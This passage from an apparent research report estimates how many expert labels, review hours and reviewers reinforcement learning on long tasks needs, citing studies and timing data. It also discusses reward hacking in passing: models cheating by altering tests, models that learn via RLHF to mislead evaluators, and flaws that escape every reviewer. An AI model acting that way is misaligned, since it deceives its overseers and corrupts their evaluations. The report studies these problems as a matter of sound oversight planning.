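2. A strong model writes 20 candidate rubrics, each based on 10 expert gradings.
3. The grader scores the 800 stories with each rubric. The three rubrics whose scores agree best with the expert's become the proxy grader, which averages them.
4. The story-writing model trains against that average for 50 steps.
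5. The expert grades 100 new stories. If the average score has fallen by a standard deviation or more, the process returns to step 1. Otherwise it returns to step 4.

Three winning rubrics per round, at 10 gradings each, used at most 120 gradings over the four rounds†, out of roughly 3,000. An estimate that left out the gradings used to choose and check graders would be too low by a factor of 25†.

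Those 3,000 gradings also helped less than the ratio suggests. The stories hardly improved after Ye and Benton first updated the rubrics. For the plans, a grader that used the expert's own prompt and no rubric recovered 39% of the gain, slightly more than the rubrics did. That baseline needed no labels to build the grader, but it still needed the expert to notice when to stop. On this evidence, a capable grader gains little from better instructions.

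Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's full critiques worked much better and required more expert gradings. In the version for the stories that used the fewest, the grader learned from 3,000 gradings at the start and 1,500 more after every 500 training steps. The first batch and three additions total 7,500, which matches the reported twentyfold reduction†. The version that used the most started with 20,000 and added 10,000 at a time. The first batch seems to need a minimum size, at least for a small model. Training the story grader on too few gradings made it agree with the expert less than it had before any training, so Ye and Benton recommend a large first batch.

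The written critiques mattered as much as the number of gradings. When Ye and Benton gave the story grader as many gradings as in the version that used the most, but kept only the scores, over-optimization began within 200 steps in every round. When they kept only the critiques, the grader did as well as with both. An expert who has spent hours on an output should therefore write down the reasons for their judgment, which adds little time and makes the label more useful.

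### Labels that only detect trouble

The rubric experiments used labels for a check every 50 steps. The fine-tuning experiments updated the grader on a fixed schedule instead, so the counts in the table leave out the checks that a cautious developer would want. For the stories, the version that used the fewest labels ran for about 2,000 steps†. A check of 100 gradings every 50 steps would add 4,000 labels to the 7,500†, and one every 250 steps would add 800†.

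A developer can't easily save labels by predicting when over-optimization will start. In Ye and Benton's experiments, it typically began within a few hundred steps, but the point varied between runs, and they found it hard to reverse. They tried to use the agreement between proxy and expert to predict whether the next steps of training would raise the expert's score. This method nearly always predicted a rise, even while the score was falling. They suspect the cause is sudden failures, such as incoherent or overlong stories, which can lower the score faster than training raises it.

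The number of comparisons each check needs depends on how small a decline the developer wants to catch. Suppose experts compare outputs from the current model with outputs from an earlier version, and the developer acts only when the result is at least two standard errors from an even split. With 100 comparisons, that happens when experts prefer the earlier version about 60% of the time. Detecting a 55% preference takes 400 comparisons, and detecting a 52% preference takes about 2,500†. A decline that matters in medicine or security could easily be too small for 100 comparisons to reveal. Ye and Benton needed on the order of 1,000 gradings to measure cleanly how well a proxy agreed with the expert.

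These numbers come from two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and the simulated expert was much stronger than the model it graded. Human experts would not have that advantage over a model at or above their level. The grader, which Ye and Benton built from the model in training, would then be more capable and might learn an expert's standards from fewer examples. But the experts would make more mistakes, so each label would be less useful. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

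### Asking only the informative questions

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reduced N in a different way, by choosing which outputs people compare. Their starting point is the simplest form of RLHF, known as offline RLHF, in which the developer collects every comparison on the original model's outputs, trains a reward model on them and only then trains the language model. They made three changes:

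- *Continuous updates.* After each batch of 64 comparisons, the method adjusts both the reward model and the language model, so that the next comparisons concern what the model now produces.
- *A nudge.* Earlier methods of this type improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to each training signal prevented the collapse without slowing the learning.
- *Directed questions.* The reward model carries 100 small additional networks, each with different random starting weights, which make separate predictions about which response people will choose. For each prompt the language model writes 16 responses, and the rater compares the two on which these predictions vary most.

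An example in the paper shows how directed questions help. A prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least disagreement was two ways of writing "positive", so a rater's choice between them would provide almost no information. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "neutral".

Together, these changes produced the tenfold reduction mentioned earlier, from 200,000 comparisons to fewer than 20,000, with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. The measure was how often a rater preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts.

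Two features of the experiment limit its use for estimating expert hours. The rater was a reward model that Google had trained on real human choices, so all the comparisons reflect one consistent set of preferences, which a group of physicians or engineers would not have. The tenfold reduction in labels is also relative to collecting them all at the start. Developers have known for years that collecting labels in rounds works better, and Meta collected the Llama 2 comparisons in weekly batches. A developer who works in rounds already has part of that reduction.

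The more striking number, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of each method,

**w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)**

where *w* is the win rate against the original model after *n* labels, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each method. Extending the curves, they projected that their method would reach with 1 million labels the win rate that offline RLHF reaches with 1 billion. No offline run in the experiment used more than 200,000 labels, so the projection extends that curve 5,000-fold†.

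The saving at 1 million labels depends heavily on the exponents. Setting the two curves equal shows that the number of labels offline RLHF needs grows as a power of the number the new method needs, and that power is the ratio of the two values of *b*. The ratio has to be about 2.2† for the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at 1 million. If it were 1.8, the saving at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold, and if it were 1.5, about 70-fold†.

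With a ratio of 2.2, the same formula implies that the saving shrinks as the number of labels decreases and disappears at around 3,000†. This is also an extrapolation, from rounded figures, but expert label counts are likely to be in this range. An estimator who already expects to need only a few thousand labels should not divide that number by ten.

Other evidence on choosing what to label is mixed. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, track which kinds of response pairs past comparisons have covered and push the model towards the least covered kinds. They report better results than several strong existing methods. Ye and Benton, however, found that graders agreed with the expert about equally well whether the stories for expert feedback were chosen at random, by how much the grader's repeated scores varied,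 or by how far the grader disagreed with the expert.

The difference probably comes from how many labels each grader could use. A rubric or prompt can use only five or ten critiques, so choosing them better can't help much. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons learns little from many of them if most are as uninformative as the two versions of "positive". If so, selection should somewhat reduce the number of labels a developer needs to fine-tune a grader, but not the number needed to write a rubric.

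### Mixing cheap and expensive labels

Experts need not supply every label. Mallen and Belrose, whose experiment gave the $64 and $1,024 thresholds described earlier, explain those thresholds by how the model learns. Cheap labels push the model in the right direction on average, even when many are wrong. Until the budget can buy enough of them for this effect to level off, each extra dollar is best spent on more cheap labels. After that, more cheap labels add little, and accurate ones start to correct the remaining errors. With a large enough budget, accurate labels can bring the model to that point without cheap ones.

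| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

Each dollar in these thresholds stands for the price of one accurate label. In the commenter's ten-hour plan for long inputs, an accurate label costs $2,000, so the upper threshold of $1,024 becomes about $2 million†, almost exactly the plan's whole budget. If the thresholds carried over, a developer with that budget should spend nearly all of it on expert labels. A developer with a quarter of that budget would do better to buy about 135 expert labels and about 1,200 cheap ones at a tenth of the price†.

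The thresholds may not carry over, because they fall as models grow. Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment on multiple-choice exam questions with three models. Neither 256 nor 1,024 accurate labels reliably brought out what Llama 3 8B knew, but the same numbers brought out most of what the much larger Llama 3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with 10 labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts. They call this weak evidence because OpenAI's service may use optimizations that the other two models lacked, and the company may already have trained its model on similar questions.

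The experiment measures how many labels it takes to bring out knowledge a model already has. A few dozen or a few hundred answered questions were enough for a model to answer unrelated ones, so Mallen and Belrose infer that it already had the knowledge. They tested only yes-or-no judgments and expect open-ended work to be harder. They also had no benchmarks reliable enough to study accuracy above 99%, the range that matters for a model working in a hospital or a power grid. Expert labels might matter more at that level, because they settle the unusual cases, or less, if the model already understands the task well.

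A search found no later tests of the three regimes on expert work. The closest is *Balancing the Budget* (2025), which divides a fixed data budget between demonstrations and preference labels at varying relative prices, for grade-school mathematics and instruction following. A commenter on Mallen and Belrose's results asked for experiments with human labellers, a more uniform series of models and difficult multi-step tasks. Without those experiments, it is safest to treat the three regimes as a reason to consider a mixture, and not to rely on their thresholds for expert review.

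### What makes the number larger

Each of Ye and Benton's results is for a single narrow task. If a developer wants expert feedback on contract drafting, radiology and compiler design, and feedback on one teaches the grader nothing about the others, it needs three times as many labels. Hilton expected more ambitious uses of models to raise the count in this way. General preference data offers little help. In Meta's Llama 3 data, 82% of comparisons were general English, about 7% were coding, and about 6% were reasoning and tool use. With the same mix, a million comparisons would include about 130,000 on those technical subjects†, and few of the rest would need an expert.

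How far feedback carries over between expert fields is the largest gap in the evidence on N.

*New skills.* A model that already has a skill needs labels only to show which of its abilities people want. A model that has to learn the skill needs more training, but not necessarily more labels. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback and without a programmed reward. The robot learned the movement by practising against a reward model, and people only had to teach that model what a good backflip looks like. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the robot's interactions with its environment.

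A new skill adds to the expert labels a run needs when its standard of quality is hard to learn. Most people can recognise a backflip in a two-second clip. The standard for a good clinical trial design takes years to acquire, varies between cases and may be only partly written down, so a grader would need many more examples of experts applying it. Asghari and colleagues list tasks where a model acts over many steps with delayed consequences as an extension they have not yet tried.

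A grader goes out of date as the model it scores changes, so it needs new labels during training. Anthropic's *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback* describes updating the reward model and the language model weekly with new human feedback. The Llama 2 comparisons came in 14 weekly batches, and OpenAI collected most of its mathematics labels over 10 generations.

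Ye and Benton tested whether renewing the grader was necessary. They took the story graders from successive rounds and trained a fresh copy of the original model against each. The first-round grader, which had been given only the untrained model's stories, did not recover the full gain, but the second- and third-round graders did. A grader therefore needs examples of the kind of work a partly trained model produces. The result also suggests that a developer who reruns the same training could reuse a late grader and buy few new labels. The experiment didn't test whether a late grader would still work for the next, more capable model.

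As Llama 2 improved, annotators marked a much larger share of comparisons as near-ties or unsure, because both responses were good. Near-ties carry less information. In the standard statistical model of preferences, if one response scores a point higher on the reward scale, raters choose it 73% of the time, and about 19 comparisons are enough to distinguish it from an equally good response at two standard errors. If the difference is a fifth of a point, raters choose it 55% of the time, and it takes about 400 comparisons†. Directed questions and written critiques both reduce the problem, but preference labels alone may be expensive and provide little information when both outputs are expert-level.

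### A low, a central and a high value

These values cover one run and include the labels spent on checking. Each label is a written critique of one output.

- *Low: 1,000.* This would pay for 500 critiques to build the grader and five checks of 100. It fits a developer who needs feedback in one field, on work the model can already do, and who starts from a model much larger than those in the experiments. The support comes from Mallen and Belrose's larger models, which needed between ten and a few hundred accurate labels, and from the commenter's guess of 1,000 for long inputs. Ye and Benton's results on open-ended work are less encouraging. Their rubric method used about 3,000 gradings and recovered about a third of the possible gain, so the low value assumes that large models learn considerably more from each label. It also leaves only enough checking to catch a large decline.

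- *Central: 10,000.* The fine-tuned grader for the research plans recovered the whole gain with about this many, and the one for the stories recovered 80% with 7,500, which leaves 2,500 for checks. A developer with ten fields would reach the same total at 1,000 labels each, the low value ten times over. Neither route is secure, since the first relies on a simulated expert and the second on the optimistic assumption about large models, but a developer with several fields and moderate transfer between them would probably land in this region. If the experts give only preferences, 20,000 is a better starting point for a single field, from the comparisons that Asghari and colleagues used, and each comparison requires reading two outputs.

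- *High: 100,000.* Ten fields at 10,000 labels each come to this if nothing carries over between them. So does a single field in which no proxy grader can imitate the experts well enough, because direct training on expert scores takes roughly this many. For a model above expert level the failure of the proxy is a real possibility, since the experts' labels would be noisier and the model better at exploiting the grader. The million labels of 2023 are no reason to go higher. Those labels were quick judgments of short texts, and a developer who had to pay for hours of expert time on each one would change the training method long before buying a million.

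## How long one expert review takes

An estimator can base *t*, the hours one expert spends on one output, on how long experts took to review similar work, or can estimate how long a person would need to do the task and take a fraction of that time. Measured review times are better evidence, but few exist, and they come from tasks that take a person hours rather than weeks. The fraction method can be extended to longer tasks, but only by guessing how review time grows with task length.

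### Measured review times

The best measurement comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on the kind of work that professionals in 44 occupations produce, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. For each of 220 tasks, experts from the relevant occupation read a request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and justified their ranking in detail. Monitoring software recorded an average of 109 minutes the first time an expert graded a given task. A professional would take 404 minutes on average to do the task, so review took about 27% as long as the work†.

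The 109 minutes in that fraction are more reliable than the 404, because the software recorded them. The 404 minutes are estimates by the professionals who wrote the tasks, checked by others in the same occupation. The paper's summary statistics for the same 220 tasks give a mean of 9.49 hours, which would lower the fraction to 19%†. Task lengths also vary a lot, with half at five hours or less and the longest at 100, so few tasks may be close to the average.

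Even so, review takes up most of the total time in these figures. GPT-5 finished a task in about four and a half minutes, about 90 times as fast as a professional†. An expert then spent 24 times as long reviewing the result†.

Times from other fields are harder to use. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 authors used an AI assistant to write a report on climate change, and the software logged 46 hours and 33 minutes of their time, or about 3.5 hours each. If the finished report counted as one output, its label would have k = 13 and t = 3.5, but that time includes writing as well as review. During the phase that took 73% of the time, the report's sections doubled in length and its references grew from 26 to 79. The final pass, which barely changed the length, is closer to pure review and took about 7.4 hours in total†. The log is approximate because it can include idle minutes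 and misses any proofreading outside the tool.

For software, the recent evidence is self-reported and gives no hours. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 code reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time each takes, once for changes that people wrote and once for changes that AI wrote. Writing feedback had an average rank of about 5.3† for human-written changes and 6.1 for AI-written ones, where 1 takes the most time. The paper interprets its results to mean that AI authorship mainly changes how reviewers become confident in a change and does not make every part of the review longer. If that is right, review times for human-written code could be a fair first guess for AI-written code, but the ranks can't confirm this.

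A search found no other recorded time per output, but it did not cover every profession. For a field such as radiology or contract law, timing five experts as they each review ten real outputs would give a better estimate than borrowing a figure from GDPval. At two hours per review, this would take 100 expert hours†.

### Review time as a fraction of task time

The second way of setting t uses a formula:

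**t = c × T^b**

*T* is the time a person would need to do the task. The exponent *b* determines how fast review time grows as tasks get longer, and *c* scales review time by the same factor for tasks of every length. If *b* = 1, review takes the same fraction of *T* for every task. If *b* = 0.5, a task four times as long takes twice as long to review.

Suppose review time is c × Tᵇ, where T is the number of hours a person takes to do the task, and experts need 4 hours to review a 16-hour task. If b = 1, then c = 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25, and a 128-hour task takes 0.25 × 128 = 32 hours to review. If b = 0.5, then c = 4 ÷ √16 = 1, and the same task takes √128, or about 11, hours to review. Both values of b fit the 16-hour measurement, but their estimates for the 128-hour task differ by a factor of nearly three.

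A single measurement therefore can't determine b. The GDPval averages fit b = 1 with c = 0.27 and b = 0.5 with c = 0.70 equally well, with times in hours†. Comparing review times for short and long tasks would determine b. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, describes the same gap in a note on the limits of its own measurements. Working out how much a model speeds up research would require measuring how long people spend prompting it, waiting for it and checking its output on tasks of a given length. METR calls this nontrivial and says it would take much richer data, such as screen recordings.

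Until someone collects that data, an estimator has to choose b based on the kind of task. Some tasks are long because they contain many separate items. Reviewing 200 contracts takes about 200 times as long as reviewing one, so b is close to 1 unless the reviewer checks only a sample. In other tasks, most of the work goes into finding a short answer. A chemist might spend three weeks looking for a way to make a compound and then write it up in two pages, which a colleague could check in an afternoon. For tasks like that, b could be well below 0.5.

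The hardest tasks to review are those whose parts depend on each other. If a model rewrites a large program, the reviewer has to check each part and also whether the parts work together, so review time might grow faster than the length of the task. METR's long tasks are like this. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they can be done separately. An estimator who takes T from METR should therefore be wary of a low b.

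The review time t should rarely be much longer than T, the time an expert would need to do the task, because the expert could instead do the task and compare the results. This limit doesn't apply when no expert could do the task. For a model above expert level, T may have to be the time a whole team would need, and experts may be unable to judge some outputs however long they spend reviewing them.

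### What length of task to assume

T depends on which tasks the developer trains on. If the score is only pass or fail, a model learns little from tasks that it always solves or always fails, because every attempt gets the same score. The most useful tasks are those it solves about half the time. The length of these tasks closely matches what METR calls the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which a model should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, averages the times of the successful attempts, fits a curve of the model's success against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

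On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. Estimates based on that suite should therefore not treat a T above 16 hours as a measured value.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new evaluations of public models. The new suite adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That would put T at about 40 hours. But Faisal adds that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates,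 so the 40 hours is less reliable than METR's older figures for shorter tasks.

There is a more basic reason to doubt that 40 hours is the right T. METR's original tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check, so they are the tasks that need no expert labels. On work that people have to judge, models do much worse:

- METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use. Its staff found none of them useful, although Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar".
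- Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports. Two of the six have the highest scores on Epoch's general index of capability.
- OpenAI's coding agents now complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article. Extending that trend to a 50% success rate gives a T of about two hours†.

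The OpenAI figures also vary by the kind of work, which a single T for a whole company would hide. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do on real work. At an 80% success rate, he puts the horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers come to each task with little context, as a new hire would, and METR says its human times are probably too long for that reason. An 80% horizon is also always shorter than a 50% one, so Naam's figures aren't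 directly comparable with the 40 hours.

But the short horizons don't prove that T is short in training. When experts give a score out of 100 or write a critique, a model can learn from a failed attempt, because some failures are better than others. A developer could therefore train on projects far beyond the 50% horizon, and probably would if it wanted the model to become good at week-long projects.

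The table applies the GDPval fraction to several values of T. All the review times are calculated.

| Task length | Where T comes from | t if b = 1 | t if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours† | OpenAI's own research tasks, extrapolated to 50% success | 30 minutes† | 1 hour† |
| 16 hours | The limit of METR's suite before November 2026 | 4.3 hours† | 2.8 hours† |
| 40 hours | A working week, as Faisal reports for recent models | 11 hours† | 4.4 hours† |
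| 128 hours | A three-week project, beyond any measured horizon | 35 hours† | 8 hours† |

Both columns give the same review time for a 6.7-hour task, the average length in GDPval, because the formula starts from the measurement at that length. A low b gives longer reviews for shorter tasks and shorter reviews for longer ones.

### How quickly a value of t goes out of date

If T keeps growing, so does t. In January 2026 METR (2026) put the doubling time of the 50% horizon since 2024 at 89 days on its enlarged suite, compared with 109 days on the old one. Faisal reports 3.6 months for the latest version, which is about 110 days. To update an old figure, an estimator can use

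**new t = old t × 2^(b × m ÷ d)**

where *m* is the number of months since someone set the old figure and *d* is the doubling time in months.

If a review takes 4 hours today and b = 1, it would take 40 hours† a year later with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or 69 hours† with a doubling time of 89 days. A fixed t would therefore be too low by a factor of 10 to 17, which is as large as the margin of error usually accepted in a Fermi estimate. With b = 0.5, the review would take 13 to 16 hours† after a year, so keeping t at 4 hours would still be a serious error.

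These rates come from benchmark tasks, and growth on real work may be slower. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from the benchmarks. The horizon has still grown at lower success rates. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. They now complete 35% of tasks twice as long, so the length they can handle at a given success rate has more than doubled†. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they give agents, which could inflate or hide some of the gain.

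Growth in T raises t only if the developer moves to longer tasks as the model improves. A developer that keeps training on eight-hour tasks can keep using the same t, at least until the remaining errors become harder to find.

### What the reviewer has to produce

Review time also depends on the form of the label. Patwardhan and colleagues' graders ranked at least two pieces of work and wrote out their reasons, so the 109 minutes covers more work than giving a score would. An expert might spend 40 minutes on the request and its files, 25 minutes on each of two pieces of work and 19 minutes on the written reasons, for a total of 109 minutes. The same parts give rough times for other kinds of label, but the split is invented, so only the order of those times matters.

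| What the expert gives | What it takes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A score for one output | Read the task and one output | 65 minutes† |
| A written critique of one output | The same, plus written reasons | 84 minutes† |
| A preference between two outputs | Read the task and both outputs | 90 minutes† |
| A ranking of two outputs with reasons | All of the above | 109 minutes† |
| An audit of the whole record, with a critique | The same as a critique, plus everything the model did | 6.4 hours† |

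The critique takes 19 minutes longer than the score. Those extra minutes are probably the most useful in the review, since Ye and Benton's story grader worked far better with critiques than with scores alone.

A preference takes less than twice as long as a score here, because the expert reads the task only once. An expert who judges several outputs for the same task saves time in the same way. On these figures, the second critique would take 44 minutes instead of 84†. Patwardhan and colleagues also expect review to get faster as a professional becomes more familiar with a task. However, if experts judge several outputs per task, a fixed number of labels covers fewer different tasks.

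The audit takes by far the longest, about five hours to read an assumed record of 100,000 tokens. A developer might want an audit because the final result can look fine even when the model cheated to get it, for example by changing the tests that its code had to pass. The record usually grows with the task, so b is likely to be close to 1 for audits even when it is much lower for judging the result. Changing what the reviewer has to produce can therefore change both c and b.

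### Help from AI models

Experts can review faster if a model summarises the work, points to suspicious passages or looks up sources. The formula accounts for this help by dividing the review time of *t* hours by *a*, so *a* = 2 halves the time.

A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that timed human experts on the same work with and without such help, so a has no measured value. Any such value would need an accuracy figure beside it, as the closest recent result shows. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) simulated reviewers checking briefs drafted for clients, apparently with AI models as the reviewers. When the reviewers knew that the drafter made errors 30% of the time, all 40 of them looked something up. When they were wrongly told 3%, 29 of 40 looked nothing up. This saved 21 simulated minutes per draft, but a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The simulation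 counted each such error as 600 minutes lost, so the average loss from errors was 135 minutes per draft, far more than the 21 minutes saved.

The reviewers who looked in the right place always corrected the error. All the time saved came from not looking, and a study of human reviewers that measured only minutes would have counted it as a gain. Studies that measure *a* should plant known errors in the work and count how many the experts catch with and without the model.

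Models can also help by choosing what people read. METR runs each model about 1,000 times on its tasks. Language models, keyword searches and METR staff flag runs in which the model may have exploited the scoring, and several people then check those runs. If a model flagged one record in ten and each audit took 6.4 hours, the average would fall to 38 minutes per record†, the same as a = 10. But experts would never see a flaw in the other nine, so this method depends on how accurately the model flags flawed records.

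Setting a = 1 is safest, with a = 2 as a test of how much the total changes. The commenter who proposed ten hours per label for long inputs already assumed help from a model, so dividing that figure again would count the help twice.

### Choosing a value for t

These values are for late 2026, for one expert who writes a critique of one output without help from a model.

One hour is a reasonable low value. It fits tasks that would take a person about two hours, for which the formula gives a review time of 30 minutes to an hour. It is also slightly less than the 84 minutes for a critique in the GDPval breakdown. Reviews would take about an hour for a developer that trains mostly on the kind of task OpenAI's researchers now give to agents.

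The central value of 4 hours fits a 16-hour task with b = 1 or a 40-hour task with b = 0.5. These two estimates are not independent, because both start from the same GDPval fraction. If the correct fraction is 19%, reviewing the 16-hour task takes about 3 hours†. Four hours is roughly twice the average review time in GDPval, so it relies on extrapolation.

The high value is 32 hours, or four working days. It assumes three-week projects and b = 1, and is close to the five days per label in the more expensive plan for long inputs. If the benchmark trend holds, models would go from week-long to three-week tasks in about six months†. A developer who audits the whole record of such a project could need more than 32 hours, since just reading it might take more than a week.

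## How many reviewers each label needs, and the hours that yield none

An expert who spends *t* hours on an output can still be wrong, so a developer may pay for more than one review per label. The remaining inputs to set are *k*, the number of reviewers per label, and *o*, the overhead.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose reviewers answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a code change is safe to merge, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three reviewers is right if all three are right, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or if exactly two are, with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, since any of the three could be the one who errs. The total is 89.6%. With five reviewers, it rises to 94.2%.

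Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula. For an odd number *k* of reviewers, each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

**q = Σ C(k, i) × p^(k−i) × (1 − p)^i, summed over i from 0 to (k − 1)/2**

where *i* is the number of reviewers who are wrong and C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose them. The gain from voting depends heavily on *p*. Three reviewers who are each right 60% of the time reach only 64.8%, and if each is right less than half the time, voting makes the label worse.

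The formula assumes that all reviewers are equally accurate. If three reviewers are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, their majority is right 90.2% of the time. The best of them working alone would be almost as accurate and take a third of the hours. A developer who can identify the best reviewers may therefore gain more by giving them more of the work than by adding reviewers.

### When reviewers make the same mistake

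The weakest assumption in that arithmetic is that reviewers' errors are independent. If every reviewer is wrong on the same 10% of outputs but still right 80% of the time overall, each must be right on 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 88.9% of the other outputs. If their errors on those outputs are independent, a majority of three is right on 96.6% of them and a majority of five on 98.8%. Over all outputs, that comes to about 87% for three reviewers and 89% for five, and adding more reviewers cannot raise it above 90%.

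Reinforcement learning makes shared errors more likely. If four out of five reviewers notice a kind of flaw, the model usually gets less reward for it and produces it less often. A flaw that no reviewer notices doesn't reduce the reward, and it raises the reward if it makes the work look more finished. After many rounds of training, the remaining flaws are increasingly the ones that all the reviewers miss.

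In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. On programming tasks, their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would have been right 77% of the time before RLHF and 56% after it†, and it would take about 70 evaluators to get back to 77%†. Individual error rates don't show how often evaluators were wrong about the same answers, and extra evaluators would help less if their errors overlapped.

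Reviewers can also make the same errors because they use the same sources. Two experts who rely on the same model's summary of a long record will both miss whatever the summary leaves out. A developer can reduce these shared errors by giving reviewers different jobs, such as having one read the code while another tries to break it.

Using an AI model as the second reviewer saves expert hours but may increase the overlap. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The grader's agreement with experts was lower on work by capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of AI agents on the analysis of microscope images, an AI judge passed 27% of the items that an expert had failed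 and failed only 7% of those the expert had passed. A judge that lenient would be least useful on the bad work a second reviewer is supposed to catch.

### Calling a third reviewer only when two disagree

Three reviews per label are usually more than a developer needs. If the first two reviewers agree on a yes-or-no question, a third can't change the majority. Two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases, so a developer who calls a third reviewer only when they disagree needs an average of 2.32 reviews per label and gets the same answers as with three. Similarly, a developer can stop as soon as three reviewers agree and get the same answers as with a panel of five.

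| Design | Reviews per label | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, all wrong on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Two, and a third if they disagree | 2.32 (2.18 with shared errors) | 89.6% | 87% |
| Three | 3 | 89.6% | 87% |
| Stop when three agree, up to five | 3.63 (3.32 with shared errors) | 94.2% | 89% |
| Five | 5 | 94.2% | 89% |

When two reviewers share errors, they disagree in only 18% of cases, yet the labels are worse. Developers therefore shouldn't treat low disagreement as evidence that the labels are right.

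When the answer is a score, researchers also add experts if the first ones disagree. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), at least two AI experts rated how far current systems could automate each task, and more joined until the ratings had a standard deviation of 1 or less. The number of reviews depends on how strictly the developer defines disagreement. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts ranked 75 skills, which are packaged capabilities for AI agents that do medical research. They gave the same rank to 37.3% of the skills and ranks no more than one apart to 74.7%. Calling a third expert for every difference would take 2.63 reviews per skill†, and calling one only for gaps of two or more ranks would take 2.25†.

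A developer can save more by predicting which repeat reviews are redundant. In *Minority Reports* (2025), such a policy cut the cost of repeated labelling by 35% and kept more than 99.9% of the majority verdicts. But the labels came from platform workers doing high-volume tasks, and the policy had to be recalibrated regularly on their past responses. A developer with 1,000 expert labels would not have those responses to draw on.

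### How often experts agree

The 80% in these examples is an assumption. Few studies measure experts' accuracy directly, because open-ended work has no answer key, but several recent studies measure how often experts agree with each other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged 908 points that human and AI reviewers had raised about papers in Nature-family journals, with two scientists judging each point. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports how experts appraised research on microbes that may cause cancer. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated AI analyses of lung-cancer data.

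| Source | The grading question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which of two pieces of professional work is better? (ties count half) | 70.8% |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | Is this criticism of the paper correct? (yes or no) | 85.8%, kappa 0.28 |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | How significant is the criticism? (three levels) | 59.9%, kappa 0.31 |
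| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | Does the criticism have enough evidence? (yes or no) | 88.0%, kappa 0.12 |
| *MedSkillAudit* | What rank should this skill get? | 37.3%, kappa 0.27 |
| *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* | Multiple-choice questions about a paper | No two experts agreed on 7.7% of items |
| *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* | Ratings of a paper on a scale | No two experts agreed on 19.8% of items |
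| *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* | How good is the analysis overall? | None measurable |

Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved. The scientists' 85.8% agreement is less impressive than it looks because they called about 89% of the criticisms correct†, and two people who did that at random would agree 80% of the time†. When at least one scientist thought a criticism was wrong, both did in only about a fifth of cases†. Since the main purpose of review is to find faults, that figure is a better guide than 85.8% to how much a single review can miss.

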